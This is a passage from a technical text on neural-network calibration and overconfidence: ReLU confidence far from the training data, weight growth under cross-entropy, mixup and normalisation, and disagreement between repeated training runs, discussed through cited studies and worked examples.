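A related form of calibration uses votes instead of probabilities. *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023) examines the hypothesis that, among images that a third of all runs label "dog", about a third really show dogs. If it holds, imperfect runs must differ, because if they all made the same errors, some images would get a unanimous but wrong vote. Jordan split the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a similar photo collection, into two groups of five in all 126 possible ways. Across these splits, a formula based partly on the hypothesis almost perfectly predicted how much test accuracy varied between runs (R² = 0.996). In the three-run example,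 where two of three runs vote for A, the hypothesis gives a mean accuracy of 0.556, close to the 0.55 from the averaged probabilities.

These tests used images from the same source as the training data. For less familiar inputs, the evidence suggests that the average is itself too confident. Rahaman and Thiery trained ensembles on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and sorted the test images by their distance from the training set, measured in a representation that another network had learned without labels. The ensembles became less certain on more distant images, but their accuracy fell faster than their confidence. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (2020) shows a simple case of this overconfidence. Four networks trained on five clusters of artificial points were, on average, extremely confident everywhere except near the boundaries between classes, and overconfident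 around the origin.

An error that all runs share makes their average overconfident. If all three runs give class A a probability of 0.95 but 70% of such inputs belong to class B, each run and their average are right 30% of the time. Because the runs agree, averaging them doesn't reduce this overconfidence.

An underconfident average reduces the overconfidence of single runs, but often doesn't eliminate it. Suppose every input in the first three-run example belongs to class A, so that the average of 0.65 is much too low. The third run still predicts B, so mean accuracy rises only to 0.667, well below the mean confidence of 0.917.

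Whatever the labels are, the runs' mean accuracy on an input cannot exceed the share of runs that choose the most popular class. If their mean confidence is higher than that share, they are overconfident, whether or not their average is calibrated. At (0,3), half the runs choose each class, so their mean accuracy is 50%, and their mean confidence of 84% is too high.

When the runs agree on the class, the test can't establish whether they are overconfident. For example, three runs that give probabilities of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 to a class that is always correct are underconfident by 35 percentage points on average.

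### Why cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights

Random starting weights and the training loss are both sources of large logits where training data are thin. The loss can produce overconfidence even when all runs make the same predictions.

Suppose a model classifies moles by a single feature x, using the logit wx. Its training data are a benign mole at −1 and a malignant one at 1, with nothing in between. Any positive w classifies both correctly, but a larger w gives a lower loss. Doubling w from 3 to 6 changes no decision but lowers the loss on each example from 0.049 to 0.0025. Training therefore increases w without limit, like the first weight in the earlier classifier example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, contrasts this with regression, where finite weights can fit the data exactly. In classification with separable classes, the late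 stages of training mostly enlarge the weights while slowly changing their direction.

The table shows the model as it trains from w = 0, with a learning rate of 1 on the average loss. The point x = 0.3 lies in the gap.

| Approximate number of steps | w | Confidence at x = 1 | Confidence at x = 0.3 | Where confidence is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.57 | the whole gap |
| 150 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.82 | −0.44 to 0.44 |
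| 1.2 million | 14 | 0.999999 | 0.985 | −0.16 to 0.16 |

Training makes the model more confident in the gap even though no training examples lie there. Any boundary between −1 and 1 would fit the two moles. If the true boundary is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, a mole at 0.3 has a 0.65 probability of being malignant, however long training lasts. The slope learned from the examples at ±1 also continues beyond them, so the model with w = 5 has a logit of 15 at x = 3.

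More runs would not reveal this error. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Here the boundary is at zero. The starting weights do not affect this limit, even if the model has an intercept, so after long training every run gives nearly the same unjustified confidence at 0.3.

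*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the maximum-margin result to linear networks of any depth, which stack layers without a nonlinear step between them. The result does not hold for losses that approach zero much more slowly than the logistic loss.

The theory is less complete for nonlinear networks. Soudry and colleagues note that their result applies to the last layer if the hidden units stop changing and their outputs separate the classes. The logit at an input x is then v·h(x), where h(x) lists the hidden outputs and v is the last layer's weights. Since v grows like v̂ log t with training time t, where v̂ is a fixed direction, the logit at an input the training data don't cover grows too, unless v̂·h(x) is zero.

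The two causes of overconfidence combine at an uncovered input. There, h(x) depends on the seed, so v̂·h(x) might be 0.5 in one run and −0.5 in another. The logit is about log t times this value, so the runs have logits of about ±2.5 and a confidence of 92% when log t is 5, and logits of about ±7 and a confidence of 99.9% when log t is 14. In both cases the two runs predict opposite classes.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a common design for images, on CIFAR-10 without weight decay:

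| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Size (norm) of the weights | 13.6 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 8.9% |

As training went on, the network made fewer mistakes on the validation images, which were held out of training. Its loss on those images still more than doubled, because larger weights made it more confident in its remaining mistakes. If mistakes accounted for nearly all the validation loss, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13.

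This growth requires a model that can fit every training label. For the 100 indistinguishable photographs, 80 of which show malignant moles, the shared logit would stop growing at ln 4 ≈ 1.39, a probability of 0.8. But a model with more weights than examples can usually tell the photographs apart by irrelevant details and fit each label separately, even when the labels are partly random.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for a linear classifier whose form matches the true relation. It proves that when training continues to convergence, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the expected loss on new data grows without limit. The predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 almost everywhere, while the true ones lie in between. If training stops at the right time, the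 predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the amount of data grows. Choosing that time exactly would require knowing the true weights, so the theorem doesn't give a usable stopping rule.

Wu and colleagues also prove that early stopping and weight decay produce similar weights. For a matching strength of the penalty, the two solutions differ in size by a factor of at most 3.42 and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

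Neither method provides information about where the boundary lies in a gap. In the example with moles at ±1, weight decay with a coefficient of 0.0005 stops w at about 5.8. This lowers the confidence at 0.3 from 98.5% to 85%, but the data justify only 65%. Stronger weight decay could bring it down to 65%, but the two training examples give no reason to choose that strength.

### Models that hedge in the gap

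Training can also lead a model to give intermediate probabilities in a gap, and the model is not overconfident there if it is right at least as often as those probabilities imply. For example, the linear model that starts with all its weights at zero has a logit of zero at (0,3), so it gives a probability of 50%.

Mixup, a common way to enlarge an image training set, deliberately trains a network to give intermediate probabilities. It blends two training examples at random and blends their labels in the same proportion. In the mole example, a blend of 65% of the malignant mole and 35% of the benign one lies at x = 0.3 and has a target of 0.65. This happens to equal the probability calculated earlier for a boundary that could lie anywhere in the gap. With these blended targets, the loss has a finite minimum, so w stops growing, and a flexible enough network would learn to give 0.65 at that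 point. Training runs that learn the same targets also agree with each other, although their data include no real mole in the gap.

In experiments, mixup made networks more cautious. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that mixup reduced a single network's calibration error from 20.7% to 7.0% and raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 66.5%. Averaging 30 mixup networks raised the error to 13.9%, because they were no longer overconfident enough to benefit from averaging. On the five artificial clusters, *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* reports that a single mixup network was less confident than the ordinary ensemble. An ensemble of mixup networks was confident only very close to the training points and was underconfident overall.

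The blended labels are an assumption about what lies between the examples. If the true boundary is at 0.5, every mole at 0.3 is benign, and a model that assigns malignant a probability of 0.65 there is wrong each time. Blending also doesn't cover every region where training data are thin. If no training photograph shows ridged skin, no blend of them does either, so the logit at (0,3) is still 3b.

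## Does confidence keep rising as inputs move away from the data?

In the linear example, the logit is 3b at (0,3) and 10b at (0,10). As an input moves straight out from the origin, its logit grows in proportion to its distance, so confidence approaches 100% unless b is exactly zero. Hidden layers let a network's logits bend, so they could instead level off or return to zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this almost never happens in ReLU networks, a very common kind, because far enough out they behave like linear models.

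### Straight lines far from the data

The theorem covers networks whose hidden units are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and a constant to get a number t, then outputs max(0, t). It is off when t is negative and on when t is positive. As long as no unit switches, every logit changes linearly with the input. N units have at most 2^N combinations of on and off, so the network divides the input space into finitely many regions. Within a region, the logit of class k is

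f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constant. Convolutions, skip connections and max pooling, which are common in image networks, keep this structure.

The proof follows a ray, which consists of an input x multiplied by an ever larger number α. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. If class m has the largest value of v_k·x there, its lead over another class j is

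α(v_m − v_j)·x + a_m − a_j

The first term grows in proportion to α while the rest stays fixed, so the top class's lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector v_k in a region. Two different vectors can still give the same v_k·x, but only for a vanishingly small share of directions, which is why the result holds for "almost any" ray. If two classes had identical vectors, they could keep the two highest scores, with a constant gap between them, however far the input moved along the ray. Hein and colleagues consider identical vectors hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

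A two-class network with one input x and two hidden units is small enough to check by hand. The units compute h₁ = max(0, x + 1) and h₂ = max(0, x − 2), and the logits are 2h₁ for malignant and 2 + vh₂ for benign. All training inputs lie between −1 and 1, where h₂ is 0, so training leaves v at its random starting value. The malignant logit minus the benign logit is 2x on that range and 2x − v(x − 2) beyond x = 2.

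| x | Difference if v = 3 | Answer | Difference if v = −3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% malignant | 2 | 88% malignant |
| 3 | 3 | 95% malignant | 9 | 99.99% malignant |
| 6 | 0 | 50% either way | 24 | over 99.99% malignant |
| 10 | −4 | 98% benign | 44 | over 99.99% malignant |
| 20 | −14 | over 99.99% benign | 94 | over 99.99% malignant |

The two runs agree throughout the training range but eventually predict opposite answers with near certainty. With v = 3, confidence rises to 98% at x = 2, falls to 50% at x = 6 and then climbs again, so confidence need not rise steadily toward the limit that the theorem describes.

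This network also has exceptions to the theorem, where both logits have the same slope and confidence stops rising but stays high. If v is exactly 2, this happens beyond x = 2, where the difference between them stays at 4 and confidence stays at 98%. It also happens to the left of −1, where both units are off and confidence that the answer is benign stays at 88%.

Such exceptions become rare with more units, because some units are then on whichever direction the input moves. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small networks to fit x² between −3 and 3. The networks used GELU units, which are common in transformers and behave like a smooth version of ReLU. In 14 networks, the output grew without limit on both sides. In the other, every hidden unit switched off as x decreased, so the output approached a constant.

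The prediction of a network of sigmoid units, each of which can output at most 1, levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These networks predicted numbers instead of classes, but a logit that levelled off at 20 would still mean near-certainty.

### Units that fade with distance

Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Each of their units responds to the distance between the input and one training example x_l, and the response fades to zero as that distance grows:

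f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues prove that all the probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. Beyond it, neither class can get more than 51%.

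The result depends on the logits having no constant terms. If each class's logit also included a constant b_k, the probabilities would approach the softmax of those constants instead of 1/K.

Hein and colleagues left open whether a neural network could have a similar guarantee. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) provides one by combining a ReLU classifier with two estimates of how common an input is, one for the training data and one for other images. Because the second estimate falls more slowly with distance, the predicted probabilities approach an equal split between the classes far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit depends on the squares of the last hidden layer's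 outputs, so it eventually exceeds the other logits as inputs move away from the data.

### Foreign images and noise

Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images that belonged to none of a network's classes. They trained four networks with designs common at the time, using weight decay to limit overconfidence. They tested the digit network on images of clothing, the house-number network on CIFAR-10 photographs, and the other two on house numbers. They also tested on noise images, which they made by shuffling pixels or generating them at random and then smoothing the result. The table shows average confidence after ordinary training.

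| Training images | Own test images | Foreign images | Noise | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 46.3% | 10% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 80.0% | 82.5% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 57.0% | 61.4% | 1% |

These networks were badly overconfident on foreign images, because none of the classes they could choose from was correct. But in every case they were less confident on foreign images than on their own test images. Confidence therefore did not rise with unfamiliarity in these tests, whereas it does along the theorem's rays.

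The same work tested two remedies. Confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA) fills half of each training batch with noise images and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on them. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first alters each noise image, by up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible, and then trains on the altered image. For the CIFAR-10 network, the results were:

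| Average confidence on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Neither method increased the error on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, which was between 8.4% and 8.9% in all three cases. Both lowered the network's confidence on images of house numbers, which were not in its training data, but barely changed it on photographs that resembled that data. CEDA also failed when someone searched near the noise for inputs that produced high confidence.

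Networks trained with ACET still become highly confident when inputs are scaled up far enough, consistent with the theorem. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor for CIFAR-10 was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after ACET. For CIFAR-100 it was 9.9 in both cases, and for MNIST it rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature also only increases the factor needed to reach high confidence.

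### Bounded pixels and gaps between clusters

Pixels have a maximum brightness, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely and remain valid. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how confident a network will be on valid images. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled-up noise images to the valid range, the ordinary networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. For the ACET networks, the share ranged from zero to 50.2%. Limiting pixel values doesn't by itself prevent extreme confidence, although these images came from a deliberate search along rays.

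The theorem also doesn't cover gaps between clusters of examples, because a gap ends where the next cluster begins. Confidence in a gap depends on the clusters on either side. Between a benign cluster and a malignant one, confidence falls to 50% somewhere, as in the earlier example with moles at −1 and 1. If both clusters are malignant with a logit of 5, and the logit follows a straight line between them, confidence stays at 99.3% across the whole gap, even if some moles there are benign.

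### Normalisation layers and transformers

Many modern networks include layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs for the current input and divides by their standard deviation. Outputs of 1 and 3 become −1 and 1, and so do outputs of 100 and 300. Scaling up the input therefore stops affecting the normalised outputs. Rashid and colleagues point out that the logits then stay bounded, so confidence cannot approach 100% along a ray. Batch normalisation does not bound the logits in this way because it rescales test inputs by fixed values from training.

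Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, study infinitely wide networks trained with squared error. They prove that one layer normalisation anywhere in a fully connected network keeps the network's output, averaged over random initial weights, within a finite bound for every input. Without layer normalisation, that average grows without limit for some training sets.

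The bound depends on the training procedure. Ziomek and colleagues show that, even with layer normalisation, there may be no single bound that holds for all the sets of weights that fit the data equally well. When they predicted a structural property of proteins, adding one normalisation layer raised the share of variance explained from 0.31 to 0.50 for proteins larger than any in training, with little change for familiar sizes.

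Transformers, the design behind most language models, have connections that carry signals around their internal normalisation layers. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) show in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that these layers therefore do not bound the output, but a normalisation just before the output does. They trained transformers to infer a polynomial from examples in the input. Outside the training range, the predictions levelled off at fixed values whatever the examples implied. The predictions of a transformer trained without the final normalisation had no such limit, but its errors still grew sharply.

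Normalisation puts a ceiling on the logits, which rules out the theorem's limit of exactly 1 but still permits extreme confidence. With 256 hidden values and no further rescaling, the normalised vector has a length of at most 16. If the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by up to 16, enough for a confidence of 99.99999%. The theorem's rays have no counterpart for a transformer that reads text, because its input consists of entries from a fixed vocabulary, which can't be multiplied by a number.

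### Drift towards a constant prediction

Some networks become less confident on unfamiliar inputs without any special training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that predictions on such inputs drift towards the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. Under cross-entropy, that guess gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. If a network were trained on photographs of moles, 80% of them benign, its predictions would drift towards an 80% probability of benign.

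The experiments tested the idea on eight datasets with three loss functions, using image networks and a small transformer for text. A second, simple model was trained to tell each set of inputs apart from the training data, as a measure of how unfamiliar the inputs were. The easier they were to tell apart, the closer the networks' predictions generally came to the constant guess. Some networks predicted both a value and its standard deviation, and the predicted standard deviations were larger on less familiar inputs, which outputs merely shrinking towards zero would not explain.

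The text result is weaker evidence than the others. For that dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, to make the shift larger. Networks tend to be less confident in their mistakes even on familiar data, so this selection alone could move predictions towards the constant.

Their explanation is that the weights of the later layers respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones that matter for the training data. The signal from an unfamiliar input lies mostly outside these directions, so it shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constants dominate the output. In the mole network, the constant part of the logit would be −1.39, which corresponds to a 20% probability of malignancy. A familiar malignant mole might add 5, raising the probability to 97%. If the same features had a tenth of their strength, they would add only 0.5,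 and the probability would be 29%.

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, had already described a similar filtering effect. They note that ordinary confidence is higher for a random familiar image than for a random unfamiliar one 75% to 99% of the time across datasets and designs, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods designed to tell the two apart typically add only one to five percentage points. Pearce and colleagues attribute the remaining failures less to extrapolation than to unfamiliar images that produce the same last-layer features as familiar ones. This would explain why the CIFAR-10 network stayed confident on CIFAR-100 photographs, since a CIFAR-100 bus, for example, has much in common with a CIFAR-10 truck.

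The default answer can also come from a small part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that fine-tuned language models respond to unfamiliar questions with the answers typical of the unfamiliar examples in their fine-tuning data. Changing the labels on those examples changed the default answer.

Predictions don't always drift toward the constant as inputs become less familiar. Kang and colleagues found that images altered to fool a digit classifier produced stronger features than normal images did and moved its predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces drifted as expected when the images were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher ages, possibly because the rough texture resembled wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus contain more of a feature the network relies on, which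 may raise its confidence.

### Why both findings can hold

Hein and colleagues scale up an input without changing its direction, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly change what an input shows while keeping its size within normal limits. Kang and colleagues' theory assumes inputs of length at most 1 and ReLU networks without bias terms in the hidden layers. In these networks, multiplying the input by α multiplies every hidden output by α. An unfamiliar direction might add only 0.1 to the logit at normal size, giving a confidence of 52%. At 50 times that size it would add 5, giving a confidence of 99.3%. The same network's output therefore drifts towards a constant on unfamiliar photographs, while its confidence nears 100% as an input is scaled up in a fixed direction.

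Ziomek and colleagues give a compatible explanation using the neural tangent kernel. They argue that for ReLU networks with very many input dimensions, the kernel is almost constant until inputs become large, so predictions vary little across a wide range of unfamiliar inputs before any growth begins.

Rocha and colleagues also consider both findings correct in their own settings, but they give partly different reasons, including normalisation layers and the fact that softmax outputs cannot exceed 1. Neither of these is enough on its own, because Kang and colleagues saw similar shrinking with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation, and the networks in Hein and colleagues' theorem also have softmax outputs.

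A network whose predictions drift towards a constant can still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If 95% of the training photographs show benign moles, a network that has drifted all the way to that constant gives benign a probability of 95% for a photograph of a carpet or of an unfamiliar kind of malignant mole. Other runs trained on the same labels would drift towards the same 95%, so their predictions would agree.

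## How much do repeated training runs disagree, and on which inputs?

Networks that drift towards the same constant agree about an unfamiliar photograph, while networks with random logits often give opposite answers. Researchers have measured how often runs differ in practice by training the same design hundreds or thousands of times. They made most of these measurements between 2019 and 2023, on image classifiers and early language models far smaller than current ones.

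The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two runs rank different classes first. Fort and colleagues write it as

(1/N) Σ_n [f(x_n; θ₁) ≠ f(x_n; θ₂)]

where f is the predicted class, θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two runs, and the bracket is 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they match. This measure ignores the probabilities. Two mole networks that give malignant 51% and 99% agree, while two that give it 51% and 49% disagree.

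### What differs between two runs

The best-known difference between training runs is their starting weights. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists several others. Training shuffles the examples into a new order for each pass through the data (an epoch). Augmentation crops or flips images at random, and some methods switch off random units. The hardware can also return slightly different results for the same calculation when it runs fast low-level code. In one test of a single operation, the difference was 0.003%. Setting a random seed doesn't control this hardware variation, but developers can turn it off if they accept a slowdown of about 15%.

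Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness at a time, training 100 networks for each. The networks had 14 layers and classified 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Pairs of runs disagreed on 10.7% of the images when only the starting weights varied, 10.6% for the data order, 10.7% for augmentation and 10.5% for hardware arithmetic. When everything varied at once, the rate was still 10.7%.

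They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed the last binary digit of one first-layer weight's starting value, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and kept everything else identical. In one pair, the accuracies were 25.6% and 25.7% after one epoch, but 31% and 41% after three. Both networks finished at about 90%. Across 100 runs with a random one-bit change, pairs disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost as many as with entirely different seeds.

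The result was similar on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where the one-bit change produced 20.6% disagreement and all sources together produced 20.7%. The effect was weaker on handwritten digits, where the one-bit change produced 0.30% disagreement and all sources together produced 0.56%.

Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change to a weight altered none of a linear classifier's test predictions, but adding a single hidden layer was enough to make runs diverge. If training never moves a weight, a change in its last digit stays that small. Runs of a deep network therefore differ not only because training leaves some starting values in place, but also because it amplifies tiny differences. Training still fits the network to the examples, so the amplified differences can be largest on inputs where the examples don't determine the prediction.

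### Why one bit can be enough

Ly and Gong (2025), in *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility*, offer an explanation for this disagreement. A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training reaches a particular outcome. In a riddled basin, every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it that lead to a different outcome, whereas small changes to a starting point well inside a solid basin would not alter the outcome.

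Their test measures the probability f(ε) that two starting points a distance ε apart reach different outcomes. For small distances,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

If φ were 1, specifying the starting weights ten times more precisely would make a different outcome ten times less likely. When φ is close to zero, extra precision barely reduces that probability. In a toy network with four weights, φ was 0.0126, so halving the probability would require specifying the starting weights about 10²⁴ times more precisely.

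Ly and Gong repeated the measurement on a 12-layer image network trained on handwritten digits, half of them randomly labelled. φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, and the result was the same on a processor that repeats every calculation exactly. Of the runs that differed from a reference network by one bit, 60.7% reached one particular outcome, so the probability that exactly one of two such runs reached it was 2 × 0.607 × 0.393 = 0.477.

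An "outcome" here is a set of hidden units that training has shut down, not a set of predicted labels. The theory explains why tiny changes matter, but as Ly and Gong acknowledge, it doesn't predict how much accuracy will vary. They directly verified the mathematical conditions for riddling only in the toy network, which had no riddling at low learning rates. They did confirm the earlier observation that accuracy varies about as much across runs that differ in one bit as across runs that differ in their whole seed.

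### Which source matters most?

Earlier studies disagreed about whether the starting weights or the data order matters more. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights did, although the order mattered more at higher learning rates. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also found the starting weights more important, while Bouthillier and colleagues found the opposite, according to Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), a later version of *Calibrated Chaos*.

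Jordan's own experiments suggest that training length explains part of the conflict. After one epoch on CIFAR-10, varying only one of the starting weights, data order and augmentation produced 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 epochs, varying the starting weights alone produced a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.158 percentage points, against 0.160 for all three.

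Jordan also multiplied one random starting weight by 1.001. In short training, this caused 7.0% to 7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for a new seed. After 128 epochs, the changed weight caused 5.14% disagreement and a new seed 5.19%. Once training is long enough, any single source of variation can produce nearly all the variation, so there is little point in ranking the sources by how much they cause.

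Jordan trained some networks without augmentation and others with augmentation but only 20% of the training images. Both groups averaged 87.5% test accuracy, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times as large without augmentation, even though augmentation adds randomness to each run. Jordan doesn't know why.

Fixing the random seed and turning off arithmetic that varies between runs makes a training run repeatable. The doctor with the photograph of the foot would then get the same 97% from every run, but the training data would support that number no better than before.

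### Equally accurate networks with different predictions

Fort and colleagues compared separate training runs with checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different moments of one run. They tested three network designs on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Checkpoints from the same run had similar weights and predictions. Separate runs reached similar accuracy, but their predictions differed much more and their weight vectors were nearly orthogonal (the cosine of the angle between them was close to zero).

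The angle alone is weak evidence, because two long lists of random numbers are almost always nearly orthogonal. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, also rearranges the weights without changing any prediction. The differing predictions are better evidence that the runs learned different functions.

To compare probabilities as well as labels, Fort and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information defined earlier up to a constant factor. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, a kind of image the networks had not been trained on. The divergence was 0.384 between separate runs but only 0.153 between checkpoints of one run. It was 0.034 between versions of one trained network that differed by small random changes drawn from a simple bell-shaped distribution. A developer who examined only one run and networks close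 to it would therefore miss most of the variation.

Separate runs are still far from independent. Fort and colleagues give a formula for the disagreement between two networks whose mistakes are unrelated. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, it is

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1² × 8/9 = 18.9%

Two networks disagree on an image when only one gets it right or when both are wrong in different ways. Summers and Dinneen's networks were each 90% accurate, yet pairs of them disagreed on only 10.7% of the images. For two such networks to disagree so rarely, both must be wrong on at least 4.6% of the images. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 1%.

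### The case that the variation is harmless

Jordan called the variation between runs "harmless" in the subtitle of *Calibrated Chaos*, based on an argument about average accuracy. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 epochs each. They averaged 94.42% accuracy, but some seeds exceeded 95%, which might tempt a developer to search for a lucky seed.

Jordan split the 10,000 test images in half to check whether the best runs were just lucky. Runs that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other, so almost all of their apparent advantage came from the particular images in the first half. Across runs, accuracy on the full test set had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, but Jordan estimates that it would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

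A run's mistakes on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 22.0% of the runs would get both right, and 21.8% did.

This supports Jordan's claim that it hardly matters which run a developer deploys if the only concern is average accuracy on familiar data. But the choice can matter a great deal for a single input, such as the first of those two images, which networks trained from nearly two-thirds of the seeds get wrong.

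Repeated runs can differ noticeably in accuracy even on familiar data. Jordan adapted two sizes of BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, training each 1,000 times. On an unlimited supply of similar data, the standard deviation in accuracy between runs would be an estimated 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose training is known to be unstable.

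### When disagreement equals the error rate

Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved a second result that makes the variation look benign: under one condition, the disagreement rate equals the average error rate. Jordan gives a short proof. Let q_c be the share of runs that assign an input to class c. Two random runs both choose c with probability q_c², so they disagree with probability

1 − Σ_c q_c² = Σ_c q_c(1 − q_c)

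If an input really belongs to class c, and a share q_c of runs vote for c, a random run is wrong with probability 1 − q_c. *Calibrated Chaos* hypothesizes that vote shares match the true class frequencies. If they do, the average error is Σ q_c(1 − q_c), which is also the probability that two independent runs disagree.

Suppose that, for each image in a set, 70% of runs answer "dog" and 30% answer "cat". Two runs will disagree on 42% of the images on average, whatever the images really show. The average error depends on the true labels. It is also 42% if 70% of the images show dogs and the rest show cats (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), but it is 30% if they all show dogs and 70% if they all show cats.

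Two other studies provide a check on this relation. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained two image classifiers: ResNet-50, a standard design, and BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested both classifiers on ImageNet and ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of objects in unusual positions and settings. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

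The last column below follows from the other two. Two runs cannot both be right more often than either one is, so if their agreement rate exceeds their accuracy, the excess must come from inputs where both give the same wrong answer.

| Network and test data | Disagreement | Error | Same wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-layer network, CIFAR-10 (Summers and Dinneen) | 10.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
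| Small network, handwritten digits (Summers and Dinneen) | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet (Summers and Dinneen) | 20.7% | 28.1% | 7.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | 16.0% | 24.1% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | 50.9% | 74.1% | 23.2% |
| BiT, ImageNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | 6.4% | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet (D'Amour and colleagues) | 25.3% | 48.0% | 22.7% |
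| BERT, MNLI (McCoy and colleagues) | 6.9% | 16% | 9% |

The disagreement and error rates are close on CIFAR-10, but elsewhere the error rate is clearly higher. Runs of BiT disagree with one another on less than half as many familiar inputs as they get wrong, and the same is true of BERT. All runs of each model started from the same pre-trained weights, which may have led them to make the same mistakes. Incorrect labels may also account for some of the errors. All 100 BERT runs gave the wrong answer on 526 of the 9,815 MNLI test pairs, and McCoy and colleagues think some of those pairs are mislabeled.

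On ObjectNet, two ResNet-50 runs agreed on 49.1% of the images but were right on 25.9%, so at least 47% of their shared answers were wrong.

Both reassuring results depend on where the test data come from. Jordan's result is about average accuracy on images like those in training, and the theorem requires calibrated votes, which may not hold on unfamiliar inputs. Calibration fails completely when the mole networks are given a photograph of a carpet. Every answer is wrong, but with only two labels, random pairs of runs can disagree at most half the time, so their disagreement understates their error.

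### Where runs diverge most

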